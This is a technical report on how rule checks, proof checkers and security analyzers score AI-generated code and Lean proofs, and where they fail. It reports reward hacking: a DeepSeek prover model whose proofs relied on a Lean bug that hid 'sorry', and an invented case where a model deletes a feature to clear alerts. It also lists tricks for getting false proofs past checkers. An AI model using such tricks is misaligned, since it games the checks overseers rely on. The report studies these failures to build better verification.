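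A good test would need a check that isn't used in training. The researchers could train one model with a rule and another without it, then have engineers who don't know the rule inspect a sample of programs from each. If the first model's programs also contained fewer violations of kinds that the rule can't detect, that model would have learned something more general than the rule. A second automatic check would be cheaper than paying engineers, but it would have to detect different things from the first. A launch record and a judge that reads the code would be a reasonable pair.

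Rules are easier to use in a reward for kernel writing than in one for security, because the program around a kernel needs only a few permitted functions and the software can record whether the kernel ran. Suppose a laboratory rewarded programs that pass their tests and raise no alert from Semgrep or Bandit. Lunghi and colleagues found that these analyzers flagged few of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, so nearly all the working programs there would earn the full reward. Such a reward would teach the model to write working code but would hardly favour secure code.

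The laboratory could add live exploits to the reward, which would be the closest equivalent to recording a kernel launch. It would then need a different set of exploits to measure the result, because the model might have learned to write code that withstands only the exploits used in training.

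## Forbidden words and fixed statements in machine-checked proofs

A *machine-checked proof* gives stronger evidence about a program than tests or exploits do. The model writes a proof, and a trusted checker verifies every step. The checker only has to decide whether this proof is valid, so Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle.

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems, including theorems about programs. A small program called the *kernel* checks the proofs. Dafny and Verus check programs against annotations that state what each function needs and guarantees.

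The proof checker verifies the logic, so only two rules remain to enforce. The proof must have no admitted gaps, and it must prove the assigned statement. A short list of banned words and one required line of text seem to be enough to enforce both.

### Proofs with admitted gaps

Lean compiles this false theorem:

```lean
theorem target : 2 = 3 := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, the word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, so that people can work on one part of a long argument before finishing the rest. Lean accepts the gap with the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'" and fills it with `sorryAx`, an *axiom* (a statement accepted without proof) from which anything follows. A programmer can also write `axiom h : 2 = 3` and then cite `h` as a proof that 2 = 3.

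In Dafny and Verus, the word to ban is `assume`. This is a Dafny example:

```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  m := 0;
  assume m >= a && m >= b;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the guarantee. The method always returns 0, which is wrong for 3 and 5, but the verifier treats the `assume` line as a fact and derives the guarantee from it.

### Searching for sorry or listing the axioms

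Now suppose that the gap is in another file. `Helpers.lean` contains

```lean
theorem helper : 2 = 3 := by
  sorry
```

and `Main.lean` contains

```lean
import Helpers

theorem target : 2 = 3 := helper

#print axioms target
```

A search of `Main.lean` for `sorry` finds nothing, and Lean gives a warning for `helper` but not for `target`. The editor shows a double check mark next to a proved theorem even when the theorem's dependencies contain `sorry`, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference. But the last line of `Main.lean` exposes the dependency by making Lean print `'target' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]`.

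To produce this report, Lean starts at the finished theorem and follows every definition and theorem that it uses. For a declaration d, the set of axioms is

Ax(d) = {d} if d is an axiom, and otherwise the union of Ax(c) over every c that d mentions.

The rule passes the theorem if Ax(`target`) ⊆ {`propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound`}, the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. This is an allowlist, so it catches a new axiom whatever its name. A mention counts as a dependency here, unlike in Makora's reachability analysis, because a proof that mentions an unproved theorem relies on it.

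Searching every file for `sorry` would find the gap in `Helpers.lean`. It would also flag comments and unfinished theorems that `target` doesn't use, and it would miss commands that insert a `sorry` without containing the word.

The allowlist rejects some legitimate work too. Rute (2025) notes that CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, uses axioms in some of its statements. Legitimate proofs may also use `native_decide`, a command that settles a claim by running compiled code. Lean records this as an extra axiom because the proof then relies on the whole compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) mentions that compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

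In recent versions of Lean, `native_decide` adds axioms whose names begin with the theorem's own name, followed by `._native.native_decide.`. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for the company's proof checker, explains how to permit them all with a wildcard, but advises against this for untrusted code because a submission could declare a false axiom whose name fits the pattern.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

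*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model with 671 billion parameters solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate mathematics competition problems stated in Lean. A version with 7 billion parameters solved 13 problems that the larger model did not. The smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which turns the size of a set into a natural number, while the larger model didn't use it. The paper described this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, which gave a proof a reward of 1 if it passed verification and 0 otherwise.

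Jiang (2025) started a discussion of the results, titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on Lean's public forum. The next day, another participant noticed that both of the smaller model's proofs printed in the paper contained `apply?`. This command searches the library for a theorem that would finish the proof. If it finds none, it prints suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`.

Lean should then have printed its warning, but DeepSeek used version 4.9.0, which had a bug. If a proof combined a failed `apply?` with certain functions, including `Cardinal.toNat`, Lean could suppress the warning along with other errors. Lean also never added the theorem to its record of proved results, so the kernel never checked it.

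A former member of the team wrote on the forum that the checker for the previous model had relied on Lean's messages and that the new one probably did too. Such a checker accepts a theorem that doesn't exist, just as a banned-name rule accepts an empty file. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the checks that the team could have used:

- Building the project would have missed the bug, because the build succeeded.
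- lean4checker, which runs the kernel again on compiled proofs, would also have missed it, because there was no compiled proof to check.
- `#print axioms` would have caught it by reporting that the theorem was unknown.

Forum users also found a nearly opposite bug in version 4.19, where Lean reported that a theorem proved with `sorry` depended on no axioms, although it printed an error during compilation. The forum's tests found the `apply?` bug only in versions up to 4.12. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who date it to all versions before 4.20.0, may have combined the two bugs. Rute argued that a proper checker shouldn't rely on `#print axioms` at all, because it belongs to Lean's user interface and can have bugs that the kernel doesn't.

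Few of DeepSeek's published proofs turned out to be false. The developer of SafeVerify, a stricter checker, ran it on the 439 published solutions to miniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, and 438 passed. By August 2025, Ren and colleagues had removed the one that failed. According to participants in Jiang's thread, the revised paper acknowledged that the smaller model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, but said that the larger model's output didn't show this behaviour. But the larger model's score in one miniF2F category had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17, which suggests that it had written the withdrawn proof.

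The larger model's 49 PutnamBench solutions had a different problem. George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard, reported in June 2025 that all 49 had passed SafeVerify. He also compared the Lean statements with the original problems and found that two were misstated in a way that made them much easier. The model's proofs of those two statements were correct, but they didn't solve the original problems. Excluding them leaves 47, the number *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) gives in its comparison with later models.

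### Comparing what Lean checked

A fixed statement can also change its meaning after someone has written it correctly. A participant in Jiang's thread wrote a few lines that make Lean read `Real.sqrt` as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Further down in the same file, Lean accepts this:

```lean
example : 2 = Real.sqrt 2 := by
  rfl
```

The command `rfl` proves that two expressions are equal if they reduce to the same thing. Here Lean has proved only that 2 equals 2, even though the required text appears word for word and the proof contains no `sorry` and no unusual axiom.

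SafeVerify catches this because it works on the compiled files. It takes a submission and a trusted reference file in which `sorry` stands in for the proof. It looks up the theorem in both and compares the statements after Lean has replaced every abbreviation with what it refers to. Here the reference theorem was 2 = √2, while the submitted one was `2 = id 2`, where `id` is the identity function.

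Comparing checked statements also avoids some false alarms. If a model renames a variable from `x` to `y` throughout a theorem, the text no longer matches but the statement is the same. By default, Axiom Math's checker also accepts two statements if Lean's rules of computation make them equal.

In Dafny, a model can make a required line ineffective without redefining anything. It could leave the `ensures` line of `Max` intact and add `requires false`, a condition that no call can satisfy. The verifier would then accept any body, because the guarantee applies only to calls that meet the condition. A checker therefore has to compare a method's whole contract with the original.

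The next table shows how four checks handle the failures described so far. The reference comparison also includes the axiom allowlist.

| Failure | Search the submitted file for `sorry` | Warning on the theorem | Axiom allowlist | Comparison with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the proof itself | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| `sorry` in an imported theorem | **miss** | **miss** | caught | caught |
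| False axiom in an imported file | **miss** | **miss** | caught | caught |
| DeepSeek's `apply?` proof in Lean 4.9.0 | **miss** | **miss** | caught | caught |
| Redefined `Real.sqrt` | **miss** | **miss** | **miss** | caught |
| Wrong statement in the reference | **miss** | **miss** | **miss** | **miss** |

### How developers screen proofs now

Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, which is a sensible precaution given the risk of reward hacking.

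For high-risk cases, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. It works as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, called the challenge.
2. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles.
3. It exports the finished proof from the sandbox in a fixed format.
4. Outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel on the exported proof and checks that the theorem matches the challenge and uses only permitted axioms.

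In December 2025, Rute called Comparator "at best, a beta version" and encouraged people to test it (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). Comparator is now part of lean-eval, a benchmark of hard Lean problems. Solvers write their proofs in `Submission.lean` and any helper files they add, while the statement stays in `Challenge.lean`, which they shouldn't edit. In September 2026, Axiom Math's prover ranked first on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, with 264 problems solved.

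Axiom Math had already published its proofs for the 2025 Putnam competition together with SafeVerify checks. According to *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days. Its solution to the first problem has 652 lines and 23 theorems, and a gap in any theorem that the final proof uses would invalidate the solution. If the checker is reliable, a mathematician only has to read the final theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on.

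Verified programs need an additional check. In Lean, the attribute `implemented_by` tells the compiler to run one function in place of another. A model could prove a theorem about a slow, correct function and attach a fast, faulty one to it. The proof would be valid, but it would not describe the program that runs. SafeVerify doesn't check for this attribute because it is hard to detect in compiled files. Developers who want to exclude it can reject any source code that contains the word.

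### When the statement is wrong

If the kernel and the comparison tool work correctly, a theorem that passes follows from the permitted axioms. No other rule in this report comes as close to a guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which someone has to translate from ordinary language.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for errors on about 10,000 problems in 13 published versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 alerts, of which 398 came with a formal certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or an unsound axiom. These figures count an error once for each version it appears in. Half of the certified errors (199) were axioms in ProverBench, the benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover.

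Many of the other alerts concerned Lean's arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. An equation such as a − b + b = a, which always holds in ordinary arithmetic, is therefore false in Lean when a and b are the natural numbers 2 and 3, respectively.

Wrong statements can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems by hand. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then solved three of them, and another prover, Kimina-Prover-8B, solved two. Some statements in ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, had been too weak, and the provers' scores fell on a corrected version.

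The same can happen with research problems. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a version of problem 124 from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean statement was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Language models can help look for such errors, but not yet reliably. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave 92 problems to GPT-5.2 and asked it to check each one for six types of error. The model found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its alerts were correct. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer still has to know what the statement was supposed to mean.

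Programs often have no textbook problem to compare the specification with. Suppose a developer asks for a list-sorting function but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and the proof is easy. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without that requirement, a reward for verified code would give the empty-list function as much credit as a real sorting algorithm.

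## Rules as benchmark scores

Benchmarks use rule checks to produce two kinds of score. A *compliance score* is the share of stated rules, such as "don't import `urllib`", that a model follows. A *security score* is the share of its programs in which a static analyzer finds no problems. Compliance rules are often requirements about the text of the code itself, so most errors in a compliance score come from the matcher. A security score also has matcher errors, and it depends on how closely the analyzer's rules match real weaknesses.

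### Unit tests plus a ban on loops

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,000 data-science problems built from 451 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Some of these questions concern the method as well as the result. For example, a programmer can add two arrays in NumPy, Python's numerical array library, by writing `a + b` or by looping over the elements. The loop gives the same numbers much more slowly, but a unit test that compares outputs accepts both.

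The researchers therefore added text rules to 19.4% of the problems. Each rule requires or forbids particular function names or keywords. In one problem, a program must return the right output without using a `for` loop. Such rules are most common in the NumPy problems (36.4%), while the problems for the plotting library Matplotlib have none.

A ban on `for` is a proxy for speed, and a slow `while` loop would pass it. But unlike a ban on `strcpy`, which has to work for any C program, this rule only has to work for one known problem, where the designers can foresee most of the slow answers.

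To measure the errors, Lai and colleagues reviewed 2,800 programs that the model Codex-002 had written for 70 of the problems. They found that 1.8% of the programs that passed the tests and rules were wrong, and 0.5% of those that failed were right. These figures cover tests and rules together, so they don't show how many slow solutions the rules caught. The problems have only 1.6 test cases each on average. A newer model could also fail in ways that nobody foresaw in 2022. *DSCodeBench* (2025), a later benchmark, criticizes DS-1000 for loosely defined tasks and a limited range of inputs.

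### Keyword checks in IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, a benchmark for ordinary text. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as including given keywords, avoiding forbidden words or using no commas. IFEval does not check whether an answer is right.

Even these checks are sometimes wrong. If a model has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts part of the sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent a match. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the software makes eight versions of each response by removing the formatting marks, the first line, the last line, any combination of these, or nothing. The response passes if any version does.

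The loose score is more lenient towards bans than towards requirements, because deleting a line can remove a forbidden word but can't add a missing keyword. For example, a response that uses a forbidden word only in its first line fails the strict check but passes the loose one. The researchers warn of a similar error with word counts and treat the loose score only as a supplement.

Under strict scoring in 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions and followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. A harder successor, IFBench, has 58 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

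### Twenty-seven types of constraint on code

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduces MultiCodeIF, which applies this approach to 2,021 programming tasks. It sorts instructions into 27 types. Fixed rules check 16 of these types, such as using the pandas library, calling a given function or writing variable names in `snake_case`. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judges the other 11, including readability and running time.

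The division is mostly sensible, because a parser can find a library call but can't rate readability. One of the rule-checked types is doubtful, because an instruction that a list may hold at most 100 elements concerns the program's behavior at run time, which no static rule can determine for every program.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the six models, meeting the constraint in 63.0% of single-constraint tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The paper concludes that models handle explicit constraints well and abstract ones poorly, but its results don't fully fit this pattern. On average, models met only 46.8% of constraints on a function's inputs and outputs, which are explicit, but 71.3% of constraints on fitting in with existing code, which count as implicit. The type of checker also varies with the type of constraint, so some of the differences may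 come from how the constraints were checked.

Scores fall quickly when a task combines constraints. On data-structure tasks, GPT-4o met the constraint in 54.5% of cases with one constraint, and met all four in 18.8% of cases with four. Most of this drop comes from counting only complete successes, since GPT-4o met 42.4% of the individual constraints in the tasks with four. If successes were independent, it would have met all four only about 3% of the time (0.424⁴), so successes evidently tend to occur together.

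MultiCodeIF scores a program by how many constraints it meets and doesn't use unit tests, so a program can satisfy "use the pandas library" and still fail at the task. In DS-1000, a program has to pass both the rules and the tests.

### Instructions that go against a model's habits

In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) tested whether developers can shorten the rules in a prompt without reducing compliance. In the main experiment, models completed 12 programming tasks with six rules each. Tang wrote the rules as full sentences, as short phrases or as a line of tags, such as `[!Y]NO_TW` for "no Tailwind" (a styling library). The wording made no measurable difference. Models followed 97.0% of the rules written as full sentences and 97.2% of those written as tags.

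The content of the rules mattered more. In each task, Tang had marked two rules in advance as contrary to what a model would do by default. Models followed 90.5% of these rules and 99.8% of the others. In one web task, the prompt required CSS Modules, which keep a page's styles in separate files, but 17 of 21 programs put the styles inside the component's code. In another, the prompt banned such inline styles, but 19 of 21 programs used them.

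The CSS Modules task also asked for the whole answer in a single file, which conflicts with keeping the styles in a separate one. Tang acknowledges this and attributes five failures to it. But every run of that task had the same contradictory rules, so the 17 failures are weak evidence about the models' habits.

A follow-up test with one model, Claude Opus, gives cleaner evidence. The tasks included eight rules against common Python features, such as the `logging` module. The model obeyed seven of them in every run and broke the eighth, a ban on `urllib`, in all nine runs. It used raw network sockets, as the task required, but also imported `urllib.parse` to split up the web address. If the developer only wanted the program to handle the connection itself, this code follows the policy but breaks the rule as written.

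Tang's scorer, which used regular expressions and some structural checks, first reported 73 failures in 1,482 checks. After corrections, 47 remained, so more than a third of the reported failures were false alarms. The causes included variables that shared a name with a banned module and banned words that appeared only in comments. A syntax tree and name resolution would have prevented both. The final audit covered all 67 failures still on the list but only 30 of more than 1,400 passes, so it was much more likely to overlook missed violations than false alarms.

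These false alarms may also explain why models that reviewed the code put compliance at 96.3%, while the scorer put it at 95.0%. Tang interprets the gap as leniency by the models, but 95.0% is roughly what 73 failures in 1,482 checks would give. Without the false alarms, there are 47 failures and the scorer's figure is 96.8%, slightly above the reviewers'.

### Harness-IF

A model may also follow a rule only because it would have written the same code anyway. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to separate such cases from real compliance. They gave coding agents 60 multi-turn tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. The rules appeared where agents normally find instructions, such as the system prompt, project files like AGENTS.md, and tool descriptions.

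To find out what agents do by default, the researchers ran nine models on tasks with the rule left out. They labelled the rule as matching or opposing the default if at least five of the nine models agreed. For rules without this evidence, they mostly relied on existing annotations. The table shows, for five of the 12 models they tested, the percentage of rules each one followed.

| Model | All rules | Rules against the default | Difference (points) |
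|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 | 5.6 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 5.9 |

All 12 models scored lower on rules that went against the default, by 5.8 points on average. These results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better. Even an agent that scored 85.9% would follow all of 20 rules only about 5% of the time if failures were independent. The true figure is probably higher if successes cluster, as they did in MultiCodeIF.

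Rules that require something accounted for 77.1% of the failures, and rules that forbid or limit something accounted for 20.8%. This is mostly because the benchmark checks requirements more than three times as often as prohibitions and limits. Their failure rates were similar, at 23.8% and 20.8% respectively. Still, a developer with a similar mix of rules who checked only for banned content would miss most of the violations.

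Fixed checks alone decided only 13.3% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.2 took part in nearly all the others. When the researchers tried a different judge on 116 verdicts, the two judges agreed on 62.1%. That is only a little better than chance, as measured by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Here it was 0.163, which implies that judges giving random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed about 55% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore put little weight on the order of neighbouring models. The gap between rules that follow the default and rules that go against it is more reliable. It also appears in the verdicts from fixed checks alone, where it averages 13.1 points. That figure differs from the overall gap partly because the fixed checks cover a different mix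 of rules.

### Style rules that a linter could enforce

Linters and formatters can check some rules, so developers don't need to rely on the model to follow them. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules, on matters like naming, indentation and line length, in the agent instructions of 100 popular projects. A language model flagged 62 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 58. Nobody searched the unflagged files in the same way, so the true number may be higher.

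The researchers call this problem *lint leakage*, which they define as repeating rules that automated tools already check. But the model that flagged the files was given only the instructions, not the project's linter settings. So the 58 cases are better evidence that a linter could enforce these rules than that a linter already did.

One example is Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, whose instructions specified two-space indentation and lines of at most 80 characters. The maintainers later moved the style guide to a skill file, which an agent loads only when needed. This saves space in the prompt but may not improve compliance. In a small experiment with conflicting instructions and older models, Huang and colleagues found that the models followed instructions in skill descriptions least often. A formatter could apply the indentation rule every time, regardless of where the instruction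 was written.

### Alerts as a measure of insecurity

A security score uses the same kind of check to support a much larger claim. Meta's *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) scores generated code with the Insecure Code Detector, a static analyzer with rules for known insecure coding practices. In some tests a model continues existing code, and in others it follows a written instruction. The detector then scans the result:

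pass rate = completions without a known insecure practice / all test cases

The researchers checked the detector by labelling 50 completions per language by hand. Its precision was 96% and its recall 79%, which they considered good enough to measure a model's overall tendency to write insecure code.

Those two figures may not hold for every model, because recall depends on how a model writes. If they did, the detector would flag about 82% as many completions as were insecure (0.79/0.96), so its errors would be easy to correct and comparisons between models would be right. But if a newer model avoids the listed functions and writes the same flaws by hand, the detector's recall falls and the model's pass rate rises, and someone would have to label new completions to notice.

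A recall of 79% is also far above the 5.6% or less that Lunghi and colleagues measured on SecEvalPlus, but they used different analyzers and code, and they used security tests instead of labels assigned by hand.

### Different analyzers give different scores

Researchers still use analyzers to judge security, although some qualify the results. *The Language of Security* (2026) labels code vulnerable if CodeQL reports at least one CWE class. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses 41 CodeQL rules but calls the score a proxy for security, not a guarantee. Its researchers also inspected 40 outputs by hand and repeated the evaluation on CodeGuard+, which adds a second analyzer.

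The choice of analyzer can affect a security score more than the method under test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) compares an unmodified Qwen2.5-Coder with three versions that use techniques for writing safer code. All four scored around 65% on security with the analyzer Bearer and around 75% with Bandit. In another comparison, language models used as judges gave much lower scores than the analyzers and ranked the techniques in a different order.

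Two analyzers can give opposite results on whether code has improved. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compares C and C++ code that ten models wrote as ordinary assistants and as assistants set up for secure coding. With the secure assistants, the number of distinct CWE classes found fell from 37 to 29 in CodeQL but rose from 10 to 12 in Snyk Code. The number of classes is a poor measure of the number of flaws. CodeQL could also only analyze files that compiled, so a count based on it may fall simply because a method makes more programs fail to compile.

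### Attacking the program

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) judges programs by how they behave when run. Each task in the benchmark has functional tests and a security test, which run on the same program. A program fails the security test only if it behaves insecurely when given an input designed to trigger the weakness being tested. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study that uses CWEval, counts 119 tasks in the benchmark, in five languages and covering 31 CWE classes.

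Such a test would correctly pass the guarded `strcpy` and fail the handwritten loop in the earlier examples with a 16-byte buffer, provided it can detect the extra bytes.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) measures how much the two approaches' results differ for three techniques meant to make models write safer code. The second column gives the percentage of programs that CodeQL classified as secure. The third gives the percentage that both worked and were secure when the researchers combined all their analyzers and tests.

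| Technique | Secure according to CodeQL | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | 54.6 | 10.2 |
| SVEN | 66.3 | 7.0 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 15.5 |

SVEN beats SafeCoder in the second column and loses to it in the third. The paper calls the difference between the columns overestimated security, but CodeQL's mistakes explain only part of it. The third column also requires the code to work, and between 37.0% and 60.0% of the outputs in the paper's tests did not work. The analyzers were especially likely to classify those broken programs as secure.

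### How deleting a feature improves the score

An invented example with 100 programs shows how a model can improve its security score by doing less. The task is a web application that includes a page where users download their files by name. If the program doesn't check the name, an attacker can enter something like `../../passwords.txt` and get a file from another folder. A rule flags every line that opens a file whose name comes from the user. The model's programs fall into three groups:

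- 40 work and check the name. The rule flags 10 of them, because it doesn't recognise their checks.
- 50 work but don't check the name. The rule flags 40 of them.
- 10 crash at once. The rule flags none, and there is nothing to attack.

The software returns the 50 flagged programs to the model. The model adds a proper check to five of the insecure ones and deletes the download page from the other 45. These changes clear every alert, but those 45 programs no longer do what the task requires.

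| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with an alert | 50% | 0% |
| Programs that an attack succeeds against | 50% | 10% |
| Programs that work | 90% | 45% |
| Secure programs as a share of working ones | 44% | 78% |
| Programs that work and are secure | 40% | 35% |

Only the last row, which divides by all 100 programs, shows that the user is worse off. Running real attacks isn't enough to expose the problem, because an attack can't succeed against a page that no longer exists. Looking only at the working programs also hides it, because the 45 programs without a download page drop out of the calculation, which raises the secure share from 44% to 78%.

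### Scoring function and security together

Researchers therefore need to test function and security on the same program and count the programs that pass both, as CWEval and secure-pass@k do. Two separate averages don't determine that number. If a share W of the programs work and a share S are secure, the share J that do both can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, W + S − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(W, S)

After the deletions, W is 45% and S is 90%, so J could be anything from 35% to 45%. In the example J is 35%, the bottom of the range, because every insecure program works. Insecure programs are also likely to work in practice, since a program usually has to run before anyone can exploit it.

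The same problem occurs with compliance scores outside programming. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models with a reward for meeting checkable constraints like IFEval's. After training, the models were less likely to solve competition mathematics problems, even with 32 attempts, and more often stated an answer before working through the problem. Improvements in either skill carried over only partly to benchmarks that require each response to be correct and meet the constraints.

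Researchers also shouldn't judge code with the same analyzer that guided the model. In the download example, the alerts disappeared because removing them was the model's task. Lunghi and colleagues found that repairing real code also removed alerts much more reliably than weaknesses. In MultiCodeIF's repair experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 63.0% to 83.4% over four rounds of feedback on which constraints it had broken, but the same checks produced both the feedback and the score.

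In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) interprets recent research as favouring measuring function and security together and using several analyzers. Using several analyzers reduces misses, but researchers have to decide how to combine the results. If three analyzers each wrongly flag 10% of secure programs, independently of one another, then counting a program as insecure when any of them flags it will reject 27% of secure programs (1 − 0.9³). Requiring all three to flag a program would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss any flaw that even one of them overlooks.

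Tests that run the program have gaps as well. Livshits argues that a failed search for an exploit is weak evidence that none exists, because real attackers can use better models and keep trying. Similarly, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* calls programs that pass CWEval's functional tests "functionally plausible" instead of correct. Each of CWEval's security tests targets a particular weakness, so a program that rejects `../../passwords.txt` would pass a path traversal test even if another page let anyone read the user database.
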